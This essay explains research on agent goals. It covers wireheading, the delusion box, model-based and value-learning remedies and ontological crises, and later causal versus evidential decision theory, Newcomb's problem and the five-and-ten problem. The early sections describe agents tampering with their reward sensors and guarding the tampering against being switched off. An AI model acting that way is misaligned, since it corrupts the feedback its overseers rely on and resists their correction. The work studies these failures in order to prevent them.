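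Without the lamp, all three designs run the boiler and score 7, so an observer could not tell them apart by their behaviour. Even with the lamp available, the first two run the boiler unless they are confident enough that the lamp will work. If they assign probability q to the lamp fooling the thermometer, using it scores 10q − 1, which is more than 7 only when q is above 0.8. A controller that scores readings may therefore behave well for years and then change its behaviour after learning more about its thermometer.

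The reward controller could raise its reward by tampering with the circuit and still keep an accurate thermometer. But to raise its utility by tampering, the observation controller has to falsify the thermometer reading, which is also its source of information about the room.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this problem in general form. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a small program d. The environment produces an observation oᵉ, the box applies d to it, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). At the start d leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any program, including one that ignores the environment.

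One comparison covers four idealised agents built like AIXI, which differ in their utility and in how they weigh the future. A reinforcement-learning agent maximises the reward in its observations. A goal-seeking agent gets utility 1 when its observations first meet some condition, and that utility counts for less the longer it takes. A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for guessing its next observation correctly, and a knowledge-seeking agent gets it for ruling out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible.

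The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be its probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in every world that has no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

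P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent with an expected reward of 0.5 switches when the probability P reaches two thirds. An agent that already expects 0.9 has less to gain and may not switch until P is about 0.91. But exploration can push P as close to 1 as the evidence allows, so a high reward from honest behavior only delays the switch.

The goal-seeking agent uses the box because it can usually fake the right observations faster than it can bring them about. Its utility halves with each step of delay, so if faking them takes three steps and achieving them takes ten, a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists is enough to make the box worth trying. The prediction-seeking agent sets the box to produce a regular sequence that it can always predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, since it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for most of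 these results but don't prove them.

A deluded agent can still be dangerous. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves, but the reinforcement-learning agent alters only its reward and still receives all its other input. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because an altered program might stop collecting the reward. Such an agent has reasons to guard against anyone who might switch off the box.

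This behaviour is usually called wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their own brains. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a special kind of reward hacking, which means exploiting a badly chosen measure. If a controller heats only the corner where the thermometer hangs, it is exploiting a bad measure, and the designers can fix that by adding thermometers. Using the lamp interferes with the measurement itself, so the designers need to build the agent so that it can't control its own reward signal.

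Trained agents may wirehead even when doing the task would bring more reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train agents with a reward that works like hunger. The agents were rewarded for relieving a need, which they could do themselves without doing the task, and their total reward had a provable limit. In both tasks, the agents ended with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it would have brought more reward at every setting checked. An exact maximiser would have solved the task, so calculating that solving it brings more reward is weak reassurance that a trained agent will do so.

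A modest penalty for relieving the need brought the agents back to the task. The same remedy works on the heating controller, since with a penalty of 4 the lamp scores only 6, less than the boiler. But designers can penalize only the kinds of tampering they have thought of.

### Scoring the modelled world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a remedy that doesn't depend on listing the ways to tamper. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its whole history h of actions and observations. It picks the program q with the highest value of P(h | q) × ρ(q), where ρ(q) is a prior probability that favours short programs. It then computes utility from the internal states of that model:

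u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the model's hidden states, and u_q gives the utility of that history. Since the agent can't see the hidden states, it averages over their possible histories. The history must include actions so that the agent can learn that some of its actions interfere with its observations.

In one of his two examples, the world contains a switch that is either on or off. The switch takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays as it is. At each step the agent bets on the switch's next position, and a correct bet earns 1. A display shows the current position, but the agent can override it to show anything, so the agent has a delusion box.

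During a training period, the agent only learns its model. It finds that the displayed value holds for at least four steps at a time, and that if it overrides the display for a step or two, the old value then comes back. Something other than the display must have stored that value, so the agent's model has to contain a separate switch. After training, the agent changes to its permanent utility function, which gives 1 when the bet matches "the environment variable that is observed", meaning the switch in the model.

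An agent that watches the display predicts three steps in four with certainty and guesses the fourth, averaging 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it permanently overrides the display, it must guess every step and averages 0.5, so it leaves the display alone. If the designers had scored the bet against the display instead of the switch, the agent could have made the display agree with every bet and earned 1 each time.

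The agent has a reason not to override the display only when it needs information from it. In this example it has to look only once every four steps, just after the switch may have changed, and on the other steps it neither gains nor loses by overriding the display. Hibbard notes that in a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model has no further use for observations. Continued observation matters more in his other example, where the utility depends on a variable that never appears on any display. The agent has to infer that variable from two others, whose regular cycle has a 1% chance of breaking at each step.

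The difficulty with this remedy is that designers write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they have to describe in advance what the agent should look for. For a game like chess, they can program the whole model and refer directly to the relevant part. If they know nothing about the environment, they can't write a model-based utility. The physical world is an intermediate case, for which Hibbard imagines specifications such as "John Smith is healthy", supported by images, an address and a physical description. The agent searches its learned model for something that matches. It may find several candidates, or none, in which case it fails or keeps looking.

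A worse result is a single clear match with the wrong thing. If the thermometer reading has always matched the room temperature in a heating controller's data, its model may use one variable for both. "The temperature" then matches that variable, the model predicts that the lamp will raise it, and the state design chooses the lamp by 9 to 7 like the others. Hibbard (2013) responds to worries about bad models in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* by arguing that they cause simpler disasters than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is true of gross errors, but the controller's model made correct predictions until someone installed the lamp. Hibbard's betting agent avoided this problem because it had experimented with the override during training.

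A utility function that depends on the state of the world can still give an agent an incentive to tamper with its sensors, because sensors are part of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a utility function that scores each state by the reward the sensor reports in it. This is formally a utility over states, but it favours tampering as strongly as a reward does. To remove the incentive, the function must assign the same utility to any two states that differ only in what the agent has done to its sensor. If the two utilities can differ by at most a small ε, the agent can gain only a correspondingly small amount by tampering.

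### Using the reward as evidence

In Everitt and Hutter's main proposal, value reinforcement learning, designers give the agent rewards instead of describing the goal in the model's terms. If the model is a neural network, they may be unable to tell which part of it represents a chessboard, let alone a happy person. Rewards are much easier to give. The agent treats the reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function and tries to maximise that function. The designers therefore fix the rule for learning the utility in advance, rather than the utility itself.

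The agent has two sets of beliefs. B covers what will happen, including the probability B(s | a) that action a leads to state s and the probability B(r | s) of then observing reward r. C covers which utility function u is the true one. C also gives a probability C(r | s) for each reward, assuming the sensor is accurate, because the reward in state s would then be u(s). After observing reward r in state s, the agent keeps only the utility functions with u(s) = r and rescales their probabilities.

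This alone does not change how the agent chooses. Suppose a chess program gives probability 2/3 to a utility function u₁, under which a lost game is worth −1, and 1/3 to u₂, under which a lost game is worth 1. Both functions give 0 to a neutral position, and the program can bring about either a loss or a neutral position. It loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to always read 1. A reward of 1 for a lost game fits only u₂, so the program expects to become certain of u₂ and to have earned a utility of 1. It has made its goal easy to reach by tampering with the evidence about what that goal is. Everitt and Hutter prove that an unrestricted agent of this kind always ranks its actions exactly as a reward maximiser would.

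They therefore allow the agent only consistency-preserving actions. For every state that the action might lead to, the two sets of beliefs must agree about the reward:

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every r

The chess program's plan fails this test because the program would be certain to observe a reward of 1, while C gives only a 1/3 chance that a lost game deserves that reward. The program can apply the test by comparing two of its own probabilities, so nobody has to find the sensor in its model or list the ways to tamper with the sensor.

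Their main theorem states that under this restriction the value of an action becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

with the sum taken over all states and utility functions. The observed reward no longer appears. The proof is short. When B(r | s) equals C(r | s), the two cancel in Bayes' rule, and the agent's average belief about each utility function after seeing the reward equals its belief beforehand. The agent still learns from the particular reward it gets, but it can't gain by steering its beliefs in a chosen direction. Losing the chess game now scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the 0 for staying in a neutral position.

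The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that B and C agree in every state where the sensor is honest, and that at least one action passes the test. For the agent to learn the true utility function, its sensor must also stay honest unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. This assumption is reasonable, but an action can pass the test without keeping the sensor honest. In the neutral position, where both utility functions predict 0, an action that jams the sensor at 0 would pass. The agent gains nothing from such an action, so Everitt and Hutter expect that it usually won't take it.

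In a toy experiment, the researchers combined five conditions of the world with four conditions of the sensor to make 20 states. The sensor could show the reward accurately, reverse its sign, always show the worst reward, or always show the best. A reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor showed the best reward. The restricted agent worked out the probabilities of ten candidate utility functions from two states that the researchers had marked as having an accurate sensor. Under most settings, only actions that left the sensor accurate passed the test.

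This method depends heavily on those two marked states. Hibbard's designers have to describe the goal, whereas these designers have to supply some situations in which the sensor is certain to be accurate and a set of utility functions that includes the right one. If the set also includes the function "whatever the sensor reports", no reward can count against that function, and only a low starting probability limits its influence. Everitt and Hutter expect the same danger in agents that learn their goals by watching what people do, since these agents could also tamper with what they see.

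### When the model's categories change

An agent that scores states faces another problem, which doesn't arise for one that scores observations. As the agent learns, it may replace its model with a better one that divides the world up differently and lacks things the utility function refers to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is a model's set of basic categories. He describes an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear in its model at all, so its utility function no longer has the input it was defined on.

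Scoring observations would avoid this problem, because they stay the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. But it would bring back the problem with the lamp. De Blanc instead looks for a way to translate the utility function from the old model to the new one.

His procedure applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. A model has a table for each action, giving the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and one more table giving the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The procedure searches for a map φ that assigns to each state of the new model a probability for each state of the old one. The new utility of a state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities.

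Good maps should let each model reproduce the other's predictions. Suppose one translates a state of the new model into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back with a second map. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about the sensor readings. De Blanc measures the mismatches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and adds them up. A program then adjusts both maps in small steps to make the total as low as it can.

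He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, new cell 2 with old cell 2, and new cell 4 with old cell 3. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3. The translated utility is 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

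This goal was an easy one because the agent can see the end of the corridor in both models. If the goal had been to stand in cell 2, the same map would give the new cell 2 a utility of 1 and the new cell 3 about 0.5. Cell 3 should get 0 if the designers wanted the agent one step from the left wall, but 0.5 might be about right if they wanted it anywhere in the middle that was nearer the left. The procedure can't determine which utility is right, because it uses only the models' behavior and not the designers' reasons for valuing cell 2.

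For the same reason, the procedure can't distinguish two states that behave alike. If the old model contained a warm room and a perfect simulation of one, with identical predictions for every action, swapping them would not change the total mismatch, so the procedure could assign the real room's utility to the simulation.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. Even in a corridor with five cells, his program often stopped at a poor map that no small adjustment would improve. The computation is infeasible for large models. The method also requires the agent to keep the same sensors and actions. It probably works best when the new model only slightly corrects the old one, but a move from atoms to quantum fields is a much larger change.

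### Tying a goal to a learned model

The problem is more pressing with learned models, because their designers don't choose the categories. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sorts such models by what their internal states are for, such as predicting what happens next, finding reachable futures or remembering the past, and describes what the state keeps and discards for each purpose. A model like MuZero's does not reproduce the board, so a utility defined on one pawn's position might have nothing to refer to.

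Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which concepts are sure to translate between agents. In their setup, two agents make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world but explain them with different latent variables, which neither agent observes directly. Each agent's latent variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so someone who knows that variable learns nothing more about the second part by seeing the first. The paper calls this condition mediation.

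They prove that the first agent is guaranteed to be able to express its variable in the second agent's terms if and only if the variable also meets a condition called redundancy, which means that either part of the world is enough by itself to work the variable out. Redundancy is necessary because the second agent might use either part of the world itself as its latent variable, and a translation has to be possible in both cases.

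The temperature of a gas in equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. It can be measured from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and distant chunks have almost nothing else in common. This partly solves de Blanc's example. A quantum model that predicts the same measurements and explains why distant chunks agree must contain enough information to recover the temperature, whether or not it includes atoms.

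The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, so seeing it leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Another agent, whose model contains only the coin's bias, can therefore infer that majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

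This suggests that a designer should define utility on quantities that leave traces in many places, though not everything people value does. The temperature of a room affects all the air in it, but how comfortable one person feels may show only in what she says. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist and that the agents must agree in their predictions. Even when both conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and someone still has to find it inside the model.

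*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes locating a person in the model instead of a quantity. A neural network learns only to predict observations. One program then searches the network for the policy of a particular human, the operator, and a second program infers a utility function from that policy. The second program favours simple utility functions on which the operator's behaviour scores much higher than a random policy would. The inferred function scores sequences of the model's internal states, and a fixed search procedure uses it to plan. The inferred function should reflect what the operator wants more accurately as the model improves.

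The designers would no longer have to describe health or comfort, but they would have to describe the operator well enough for a program to pick one human out of everything the model represents. The proposal lists this as an unsolved problem, since the search might settle on a chess program or a thermometer, which pursue simpler goals more reliably than people do. It also notes that if the model's categories are very different from ours, a preference for simple utility functions may select strange ones.

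Some recent agents learn the categories and the goal together. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. The agent knows which actions it can take but not what they do or what earns a reward. It builds a list of object types and properties, keeps a list of candidate goals in ordinary language, and writes two Python programs, one to predict the effects of actions and one to predict reward. It plans by running both programs forward. If the agent changes its object types, it can rewrite the reward program to fit them, so that it can still interpret its goal. This works because the agent can check its guesses against the puzzle's own rewards. An agent with a fixed utility function has no such check, so if the function is matched to the wrong part of a learned model, the agent will not treat any observation as evidence of the error.

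## What counts as an effect of the agent's own action

An agent that scores the right part of its model still needs the model to supply the probability of each outcome given each action. In the delivery robot example, this probability was unambiguous because nothing that closed the bridge also influenced the robot's choice of route. When a hidden fact affects both the action and the outcome, "the probability of the outcome given the action" can mean either how likely the outcome would be if something outside the agent set the action, or how likely the outcome is once we learn that the agent chose that action.

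Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) give an everyday example in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. Looking at cat pictures online may be a way of putting off work, and it may also be a sign that the air in the room is bad. Closing the browser ends the procrastination but doesn't improve the air.

A chess program can ignore the distinction between what its action changes and what its action is evidence of, because the board holds no information about the program. Other machines may not be able to ignore it. A robot's surroundings, for example, might contain copies of its software, people who have studied its code, or a fault that affects both its choices and its results. Its action then both changes the world and provides evidence about it.

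### Two ways to take the expectation

Let s be the hidden state, a the action and e the percept that follows. Everitt and colleagues give the agent a world model with three parts: the probability P(s) of each hidden state, the probability P(a | s) that an agent in that state takes action a, and the probability P(e | s, a) of each percept. The middle part is unusual, since it is a prediction of the agent's own behaviour. The two expected utilities are

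Causal: Σₛ P(s) × Σₑ P(e | s, a) × u(e)

Evidential: Σₛ P(s | a) × Σₑ P(e | s, a) × u(e)

Under causal decision theory, the agent should maximise the first expression, and under evidential decision theory, the second. The two expressions differ only in the term for the probability of the hidden state.

The causal expectation treats the action a as an intervention. In Judea Pearl's theory of causality, a model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Here the arrows run from the hidden state s to a, from s to e and from a to e. Intervening on a means setting its value directly and deleting the arrow from s to a. The calculation then no longer includes P(a | s), so the action carries no information about s. The evidential expectation keeps the arrow and applies Bayes' rule, P(s | a) = P(a | s) × P(s) / P(a). If agents in every hidden state are equally likely to choose a, P(s | a) equals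 P(s) and the two formulas give the same result.

They disagree in the following case. Half of all agents carry a parasite that lowers their utility by 10. It also makes its hosts fond of cats, so carriers pet a cat with probability 0.8 and other agents with probability 0.2. The pleasure of petting a cat adds 1 to utility, and petting can't transmit the parasite. An agent that doesn't know whether it is a carrier now has to decide whether to pet a cat.

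By Bayes' rule, 80% of the agents that pet are carriers, compared with 20% of those that don't.

| Action | Causal expectation | Evidential expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 |
| Don't pet | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 |

The causal agent pets the kitten and the evidential agent doesn't. On the causal calculation, petting has 1 more unit of expected utility than not petting, however common the parasite is, because each agent either already carries the parasite or doesn't, and is better off petting in both cases. The evidential agent gives up that unit because refusing is evidence that it is healthy, even though refusing does nothing for its health.

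Even a weak correlation is enough to make the evidential agent refuse. If carriers pet with probability q and other agents with probability 1 − q, the evidential agent refuses whenever q is above 0.55.

### An agent that notices its own inclination

Defenders of evidential theory have a reply, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. A parasite can influence the agent's action only through the agent's beliefs and desires, which the agent can notice before acting. Once the agent has noticed them, the action gives it no further evidence about whether it has the parasite.

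Suppose the parasite works by producing an urge to pet, which 80% of carriers and 20% of other agents feel, and that agents normally do what they have the urge to do. An agent that notices the urge gives itself an 80% chance of being a carrier, whatever it does next. Petting then scores 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and not petting scores 0.8 × (−10) = −8. An agent that notices no urge puts the chance at 20%, so petting scores −1 and not petting scores −2. Both agents pet the kitten, which is the correct choice under the causal theory. The table's −2 for not petting makes it look like the better choice only to an agent that doesn't know whether it has the urge.

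Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after an imagined tickle that reveals the hidden state. Saira Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) states the condition formally. If T fully describes the agent's beliefs and desires, then P(s | a, T) = P(s | T), so T screens off the act from the state.

An agent with a programmed utility function seems unusually well placed to use this reply, because its desires are written down and it may be able to read them. But the reply fails if the hidden state also affects the choice through something the agent can't inspect, such as a hardware fault that biases its calculations. The reply also has an awkward consequence in the most famous case of this kind.

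### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and a closed one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff on the evidential reading is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The causal reading treats the contents as already fixed, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever probability the agent gives the million. At a probability of one half, for example, one box is worth $500,000 and two are worth $501,000. The problem has the same structure as the parasite case, with the prediction in place of the parasite, yet it is easy to feel both that one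 should pet the kitten and that one should leave the $1,000 behind. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

The evidential agent takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. This is why Everitt and colleagues think problems of this form are fairly common. Employers try to predict whether applicants are trustworthy, and do somewhat better than chance. Someone who can read an AI system's source code might do much better.

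If knowing its own inclination lets the evidential agent pet the kitten, the same knowledge should make it take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Once it knows which way it leans, its estimate of what the closed box contains is settled, and the extra $1,000 is worth having either way. The tickle defence therefore corrects evidential theory's answer in the parasite case, but it also makes the agent give up the million in Newcomb's problem.

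Whether deliberation gets that far depends on how one models it. Khan describes a model by Brian Skyrms in which the agent raises its probability of choosing whichever option currently scores higher, treats the new probability as fresh evidence about the boxes, and repeats. An evidential agent that starts undecided ends up most probably taking one box, so the two theories still disagree. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds a second process, in which the correlation between act and state fades as the agent comes to understand its own reasons. His agent ends up taking both boxes, though he allows an exception for cases where the predictor knows something about how the agent decides that the agent can't discover by deliberating.

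Khan finds that Huttegger's result does not carry over to Death in Damascus, a case that is also a problem for causal theory. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already decided whether to look in Damascus or Aleppo, and he is very good at predicting where people go. Survival is worth 10, and fleeing to Aleppo lowers her utility by 1. On the causal reading, leaning towards staying gives her reason to think that Death will be in Damascus, so fleeing looks better, and leaning towards fleeing has the reverse effect. Some causal theorists have her use a random device that sends her to Aleppo with a probability slightly below one half. A simple evidential agent stays, since she expects to die in either city and fleeing would lower her utility.

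Suppose that Tereza starts with a 1% chance of Death being in Aleppo if she stays and 99% if she flees, and that deliberation draws the two figures together. If they meet at 50%, staying scores 5 and fleeing 4, so she stays. If they meet anywhere below 45%, she flees. Either way she ends up certain, unlike the causal agent with its random device. Khan shows that only a very particular path of deliberation would make the two theories agree here. In Newcomb's problem the path makes no difference, because taking both boxes is better wherever the figures meet.

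### Does the richer agent choose better?

Evidential theorists often point out that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Everitt and colleagues accept this kind of test and judge an agent by whether it gets the most utility.

Causal theorists answer that the predictor offered people who take one box a better choice. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. An agent that takes both boxes and finds only $1,000 would have found nothing if it had taken only the opaque box. Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) adds that for almost any two decision theories, it is possible to invent a case in which people who follow one earn more on average than people who follow the other. It also describes a case with several choices over time in which evidential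 agents predictably earn less.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, gives an example of the same problem. An AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can read the system's code finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the system would pay if she demanded money. She sends the demand, with a full explanation, only if there is a scandal or the system would pay, but not both.

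Suppose she demands $100 million. Once the demand has arrived, paying is evidence that there is no scandal and refusing is evidence that there is one, so the evidential agent pays $100 million to avoid the news that it has lost $150 million. Paying can't prevent a scandal, and being willing to pay only makes the system a target. A system that would pay gets the demand 99.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for one that would refuse. The causal agent refuses and ends up richer in this case.

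### Decisions in sequence

Most agents act more than once, and their earlier and later actions might count as evidence too. Everitt and colleagues extended causal and evidential decision theory to this setting, using a recursive value calculation like Bellman's. At each step the agent needs a probability for its next percept, given the history so far. They found one natural causal version and two evidential ones.

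The action-evidential agent updates its beliefs about the hidden state on the action it is about to take. The policy-evidential agent updates on its whole plan, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. The causal theory has no separate action and policy versions, because neither a single intervention nor a series of future interventions is evidence about the hidden state.

All three agents treat their past actions as evidence. A causal agent raises its estimate of carrying the parasite from 50% to 80% only after it has petted the kitten.

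The two evidential agents disagree when a doctor can remove the parasite for a fee of 4. An agent that skips the doctor will later meet a kitten if it isn't a carrier, but only a fifth of the time if it is. Both agents would refuse the kitten. The action-evidential agent doesn't yet treat that refusal as evidence about its health. It expects a 40% chance of falling ill without ever seeing a kitten and values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it pays the fee. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan to refuse as a sign of health even before it meets a kitten. This lowers the 40% to about 32% and raises the value of skipping the doctor to about −3.5, so it goes untreated.

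Two other cases add a step before Newcomb's problem. In one, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. In the other, it can look inside the closed box first.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Newcomb with contract | don't sign, one box | don't sign, one box | sign, one box |
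| Newcomb with looking | don't look, one box | don't look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Parasite | don't pet | don't pet | pet |
| Parasite with doctor | doctor, don't pet | no doctor, don't pet | doctor, pet |

The causal agent signs the contract if it can do so before the prediction, because signing may then cause the predictor to fill the box. It pays $300,000 to commit itself to taking one box, which the evidential agents do without paying. But the evidential agents turn down a free look at the box's contents, because they would take both boxes after looking. Taking one box without looking is worth $990,000 to either of them. Looking is worth $501,000 to the action-evidential agent and $11,000 to the policy-evidential agent, which already treats its plan to take both boxes as evidence that the closed box is empty.

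Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither family is the final answer, since the causal agent does worse in the Newcomb problems and the evidential agents do worse in the parasite problems. A causal theorist would not accept their judgment about the Newcomb problems, for the reason Wells gives.

A less famous result in the same work probably has more practical importance. Designers have to decide which uncertainty to place in the hidden state and which to treat as plain chance in the environment. Moving it from one to the other leaves both evidential agents' choices unchanged, but it can change the causal agent's. Suppose the designers leave the parasite out of the model and record only that 80% of agents that pet turn out to be ill, compared with 20% of those that don't. There is now no arrow to delete, so the causal agent also calculates −7 and −2 and refuses the kitten. A causal agent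 is thus only as good as its causal diagram, and Everitt and colleagues know of no general rule for drawing one. (Richens and Everitt's theorem about competent agents suggests that good performance under enough alterations would force the agent to learn the right one.)

### When the agent can predict itself

The tickle defence requires the agent to know itself well. But complete self-knowledge creates another problem, because the agent may then be able to work out what it will do before it has decided.

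The evidential formula is undefined for any action a that the agent is certain it won't take, because P(a) is then 0 and P(e | a) is 0 divided by 0. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the model to give every action some positive probability, even though the agent's actual policy is fixed.

Another way to avoid it is to reason by proof instead of by probability. Vladimir Nesov's forum essay *Controlling Constant Programs* describes an agent that knows its own code and its world's code. The world program for Newcomb's problem runs the agent's code once for the prediction and once for the choice, then returns the money earned. The program has no input that the agent could set, but the agent may be able to prove that the program returns 1,000,000 if the agent outputs "one box" and 1,000 if it outputs "both". If so, it takes one box. The agent works out from the code that the prediction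 depends on its choice, without having to be told.

When an agent compares two actions by working out what would happen if it took each, one of its two "if" statements has a false condition, because it will take only one of the actions. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this can lead an agent to choose wrongly even in a very simple decision, the five-and-ten problem.

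The agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and its utility is the money it gets. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the 5, because 5 is more than 0.
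2. The first half of S is then true, since the agent takes the 5 and gets 5.
3. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the 10 and the condition is therefore false.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can establish this too, since it can read its own code.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, S is true", it can prove S. So S does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the 5.

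The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would earn nothing, and the proof is valid only because the agent rejects the $10. Thinking for longer doesn't help. Experience doesn't either, because the agent never takes the $10, so it never sees what it would have earned.

An agent that looks for short proofs first will do better in a world this simple, because the sensible proof is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that misleading proofs can also be short, and that these proofs hardly lengthen as the world becomes harder to predict. In a complicated world, the agent may well find a misleading proof first.

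Demski and Garrabrant use the example of the two banknotes to show that we can't yet say exactly what an agent should be working out when it considers an action it won't take, though no one expects an actual robot to get stuck on that choice. People somehow manage to consider such actions. Someone who is sure to take the $10 might think "I'd have to be blind to take the 5", which is absurd but harmless, because it counts against the worse option.

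### The proposed remedies

If an agent can never be perfectly sure of its own action, because its hardware might fail, then every action has a positive probability, but that doesn't make the action's score sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always turns left and thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and do all sorts of harm. It therefore expects turning right to be terrible and keeps turning left. The cosmic ray plays the same role here as the parasite in the earlier case.

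Another remedy, the chicken rule, has the agent do the opposite of whatever it proves it will do. If it proves that it will take the 5, it takes the 10. A sound proof system can then never prove that the agent won't take the 10, so the second half of S no longer follows automatically. In the discussion below *Decision Theory* (2018), an online version of the same material, Garrabrant says that such an agent, given enough time, will prove that taking the 5 earns 5 and taking the 10 earns 10. But the rule has to cover every form of the forbidden proof. A program that finds proofs haphazardly might prove "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the 5" by itself, and the circular reasoning would return. The chicken rule also removes the tickle defence, which depends on the agent knowing what it will choose. An evidential agent that can't foresee its choice can still treat that choice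 as evidence, so it would pay the blackmailing researcher.

Forced exploration goes further by making the agent actually take each action occasionally, at random and without warning, so that it has experience of taking the 10. One problem is that some actions can't be undone, and an agent that tries everything will eventually try switching itself off. The agent might instead learn from simulated worlds in which the random draw came out differently, but Garrabrant notes that this works only if nothing else in the environment learns from those worlds.

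A subtler problem is that a random action may have different results from the same action done on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may fail to foresee the theft or may forgive it as a freak event, so the agent concludes that stealing is profitable, though an agent that stole as a policy would never get the job. Garrabrant thinks that true randomness in effect gives the agent the causal reading, because the random draw cuts the link between the action and its usual causes. If so, forced exploration solves the five-and-ten problem, but the agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

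Some later decision theories do not evaluate actions one at a time. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent does what it would have committed to doing before it saw any evidence. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoff gives him an incentive to state his true belief.

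If Alice holds a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will conclude that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a full dollar whenever she holds a high one. With that policy, she loses 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 every time and she loses 25 cents. An updateless Alice keeps even a low card hidden, and she also takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

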